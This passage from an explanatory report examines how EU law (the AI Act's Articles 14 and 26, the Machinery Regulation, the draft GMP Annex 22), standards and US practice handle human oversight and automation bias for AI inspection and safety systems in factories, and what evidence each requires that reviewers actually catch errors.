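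The European Commission's *Article 26* lists the duties of the deployer, in this case the plant. The plant must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities. Employers must also tell affected workers and their representatives before starting to use such a system at work.

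The plant has to keep the system's logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months may be too short for measuring how well human review works. If a customer returns a cracked part after eight months, a plant that has already deleted its logs can't check whether the AI flagged the part or who released it. It makes more sense to keep the logs for as long as errors take to be discovered.

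Neither article sets a share of errors that a reviewer must catch, a maximum number of cases per hour or a test for reviewers.

### Which factory systems are high-risk?

Two ways of being classed as high-risk matter most to industry. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that needs an independent safety assessment under EU law, such as pressure equipment. It can also be high-risk because its use is on the Act's list, which includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.

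In July 2026 the EU clarified the term "safety component" in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). A system used solely for non-safety aspects of quality control, performance optimisation or automation is not a safety component. But if its failure would endanger health and safety, it is one after all. Applied to typical industrial systems, the rules give roughly these results:

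| System | Likely classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Camera that rejects scratched housings | Not high-risk | Quality control without a safety purpose |
| Model that recommends oven settings to save energy | Usually not high-risk | Optimisation, unless its failure would endanger people |
| Camera that stops a press when it detects a hand | High-risk if the product needs independent assessment | Safety function in a machine |
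| System that closes a gas-supply valve when the pressure is dangerous | High-risk | Safety component of critical infrastructure |
| Software that assigns cases to inspectors according to their past errors | Possibly high-risk | Allocates work by individual behaviour |

The last row concerns some of the deferral systems described earlier. The Act lists AI that allocates tasks based on workers' individual behaviour or evaluates their performance. A plant that installs such software to improve human review might therefore also have to arrange human oversight of the software.

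Some inspection systems are hard to classify. A camera that checks brake discs for cracks may be a safety component, because a missed crack could kill a driver. But the camera stays in the factory, and the Act defines a safety component as part of a product or of an AI system. The amended wording doesn't clearly settle the question, so the plant would need legal advice, though a missed crack is equally dangerous whether or not the camera is classed as high-risk.

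The European Commission published draft guidelines with examples in May 2026, before the amendments, and planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026). The law firm Cuatrecasas reports that, for critical infrastructure, the draft counts only systems that directly protect physical integrity, not those that merely inform people or optimise a process. For example, a water company's AI system that prevents burst pipes would count, but one that schedules pumps to save electricity would not.

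The draft also covers AI agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose, according to another law firm, Arthur Cox. So a company probably couldn't avoid the rules by splitting a safety shutdown among several agents.

The Act doesn't require a human reviewer for a camera that only looks for scratches. The plant must still take measures to support AI literacy among the staff who operate the camera. Since the amendments, the plant explicitly does not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level of knowledge.

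### Dates and the treatment of machinery

The high-risk rules apply to the uses listed in the Act, such as critical infrastructure, from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council postponed the rules partly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

Older systems can remain exempt from the rules for longer. A supplier that sells the first unit of a pressure-monitoring system before August 2028, for example, can keep selling identical units afterwards without meeting the new requirements, unless it changes the design significantly. The exemption also covers the plants that use the system. A company that regularly sends retrained models to its devices would have to judge whether each update is a significant change.

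The July 2026 amendments removed most of the AI Act's direct requirements for AI in machinery because they might overlap with the Machinery Regulation, which covers machines sold in the EU. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The regulation itself applies from 20 January 2027 with no transition period, according to *EU Machinery Regulation 2027* (2026), a guide for importers by the sourcing company Hansato. Manufacturers may therefore have to comply with it for up to 18 months before the AI requirements apply.

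The requirements that the Commission must carry over include human oversight under Article 14, quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports, but not Article 26. The manufacturer of a press with an AI safety system will have to build in the means for a person to oversee it. But the amendments don't tell the Commission to require the factory to assign someone with the competence and authority to use them. The factory still has its ordinary workplace-safety duties, which aren't specific to reviewing AI.

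### Who has to prevent automation bias?

The AI Act mentions automation bias only among the provider's duties, although the deployer controls many of its causes. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) criticises this division of responsibility. A provider can redesign an inspector's screen, but the deployer decides how many boards the inspector has to check and whether the inspector gets a break.

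Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a deployer's duty to provide competence, training and support should include making reviewers aware of automation bias, as far as the deployer controls its causes. This reading is plausible, but Article 26 does not say so explicitly. They also expect some providers to treat their own duty as mere notification, which might mean adding a sentence to the manual that says people tend to trust the system too much. They consider this insufficient because the Act requires oversight to be effective. The flight simulation supports their view, since participants knew that the computer aid could be wrong and still followed it.

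Providers could also make reviewers distrust the system too much. A system that presents every verdict as doubtful would encourage reviewers to overrule it, and the provider could describe that design as compliance. The plant would then pay for the good boards that its inspectors scrap.

Even if the law made someone clearly responsible, automation bias would be hard to prove in a particular case. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that reviewers miss 20% of certain defects when the AI's verdict is hidden and 30% when the screen shows "good". About a third of the misses made with the verdict showing are then due to it. If one cracked part reaches a customer, nobody can tell whether the verdict caused that miss. Laux and Ruschemeier also note that a single decision is rarely enough to show bias, and that recreating the situation as an experiment would probably cost too much for a court case.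 They expect courts to rely on psychologists, who could examine the instructions given to reviewers and the time stamps of their decisions.

A court would also have to know what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of hiring, where a provider, an employer and a judge may disagree about which result is fair. The right decision is easier to establish for a circuit board, which the plant can test electrically, than for a maintenance prediction that nobody can check afterwards. A plant that runs controlled tests of its reviewers would have much better evidence than a court could reconstruct, though some of it could be used against the plant.

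### Oversight that exists only on paper

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, collected cases of failed human oversight in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). The document is not legal guidance, and its examples come mostly from public services, medicine and transport, but several of the mistaken assumptions it describes would be just as easy to make in a factory.

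An operator should be able to show that people with formal authority to overrule an AI system can use that authority in practice. From 2014 to 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers were allowed to change the result, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes. A line supervisor would be in a similar position if the written procedure allowed them to stop the line but the production manager criticised them for every stop.

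Another assumption is that a system will hand over the cases it can't deal with, but it may not recognise those cases, as with the new types of defect discussed earlier.

The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from previous research. Three are the information, authority and means to intervene discussed earlier. The fourth is that reviewers have intentions that fit their role, which depends partly on management. In Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, which automatically identified supposed overpayments of welfare benefits, staff could have questioned the debt notices, but many processed them without a proper review, partly because performance targets rewarded volume. Evidence that a reviewer can act should therefore include the reviewer's targets and bonuses as well as the job description.

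The EDPS recommends regular outside audits of how far reviewers depend on the system. One audit of a Spanish tool for assessing the risk of domestic violence found that police followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. Whether that rate is too high depends on how often the tool was right. The EDPS also recommends showing trainees real examples of the system's mistakes, and describes the fake threats used in airport screening as a way to keep reviewers attentive.

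### Stricter rules for medicines

Annex 22 is a proposed addition on AI to the EU's good manufacturing practice guidelines for medicines. It covers models that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, so it would apply to a camera that inspects vials even where the AI Act doesn't treat the camera as high-risk. The public consultation ended in October 2025, and a year later *EU GMP Annex 22* (2026), a guide by the software company IntuitionLabs, still described the annex as a draft.

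The PIC/S draft includes a rule for companies that test a model less thoroughly because a person makes the final decision. Such a company would have to describe the operator's responsibility, keep records of the reviews, and monitor the operator's training and consistent performance "like any other manual process". If the process is critical and the model has had little testing, people might have to review or test every output.

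This comes closer than the AI Act to requiring evidence that reviewers catch errors. It also allows human review to make up for weaker testing, which the EDPS warns against. Suppose a company tests its model on 59 defective vials and the model finds them all. As with seeded faults, this can show that the miss rate is below 5%, but not that it is below 1%. If the company relies on inspectors to catch defects the model misses, it needs to know how often they do. An annual test in which they inspect vials without the model wouldn't measure this, because people may search less carefully after a machine has passed a vial. The company would have to design its own test and set a pass mark, because the draft provides neither.

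The draft would also require the company, while testing a model, to record which features led to each decision, for instance with heatmaps, and have people check whether those features were relevant. If the model's confidence is very low, the company should consider having it report "undecided" instead of guessing. After any change to the model, the process or the objects in front of the camera, the company would have to evaluate whether to retest the model. Shinier vials from a new supplier would therefore count as a change even if the software stayed the same.

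The draft's ban on language models in critical uses is the part most likely to change, and the European Medicines Agency was reassessing it in mid-2026. GMP Publishing reports that many respondents to the consultation wanted rules based on risk instead of a ban on particular technologies. The draft already allows language models in less critical uses if a qualified person is responsible for checking that their output is suitable. If the final version extends this arrangement to critical uses, evidence that these people catch errors will matter much more.

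### Standards on human oversight

A manufacturer that follows a European "harmonised" standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, have been drafting such a standard on logging, transparency and human oversight. In the meantime, Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has published guidance on Article 14, but the guidance refers to the 2024 version of the Act.

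Laux and Ruschemeier want the European standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI. They suggest that testing every oversight arrangement for automation bias would be the "gold standard", but expect little support for such an expensive requirement. Their cheaper alternative is a checklist of the bias's known causes and remedies, verified by psychologists. A checklist could show that reviewers have enough time and a clear screen, but not that they find defects.

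International standards are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, describes how an organisation should manage AI, and auditors can certify a company against it. A certificate shows that the company has a management system with assigned roles and procedures, but it doesn't give a detection rate for the inspectors on a particular line. ISO/IEC TS 8200, from 2024, covers the controllability of automated AI systems, including how control passes between a system and a person. ISO and IEC have also been preparing guidance on human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105.

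### The American approach

The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 14 for factories. The 2025 guidance on operational technology from CISA and its partners is advice, and regulators otherwise apply each industry's existing rules. Drug manufacturers, for example, have long had to maintain a quality unit with the authority to approve or reject products. In April 2026 the Food and Drug Administration included a subsection on "Inappropriate Use of Artificial Intelligence in Pharmaceutical Manufacturing" in a warning letter, according to the software company Scilife.

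This approach applies whether or not a system counts as high-risk, and a manufacturer can't avoid responsibility by blaming its software. But companies get less detail in advance about what a reviewer needs, and some may learn it only from a warning letter sent to them or a competitor.

### Three kinds of evidence

The table sorts these requirements by what they would lead a company to document:

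| Instrument | A reviewer exists | The reviewer can act | Errors are caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 (provider) | Not covered, since the deployer assigns people | Understandable output, override and stop functions | Oversight must be "effective", with no measure given |
| AI Act, Article 26 (deployer) | Assigned people | Competence, training, authority and support | Monitoring and logs, but no detection rate |
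| Machinery Regulation, planned AI additions | No duty for the factory on the list | Functions built in by the manufacturer | To be decided |
| Annex 22, draft | Written description of the operator's responsibility | Monitored training | Monitored performance, if the company has reduced model testing |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Assigned roles | Training and procedures | Measures chosen by the company |
| US guidance on operational technology | Recommended | Training and manual fallback recommended | No detection rate |

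On the circuit-board line, a shift plan would show that an inspector was at the station. The plant could run a monthly drill in which the inspector has to stop the line, and record how long that takes. Seeded tests would show whether the inspector catches the AI's mistakes. None of the laws or standards in the table requires an ordinary electronics plant to run such tests, so a customer who wants the results has to ask for them in the contract.
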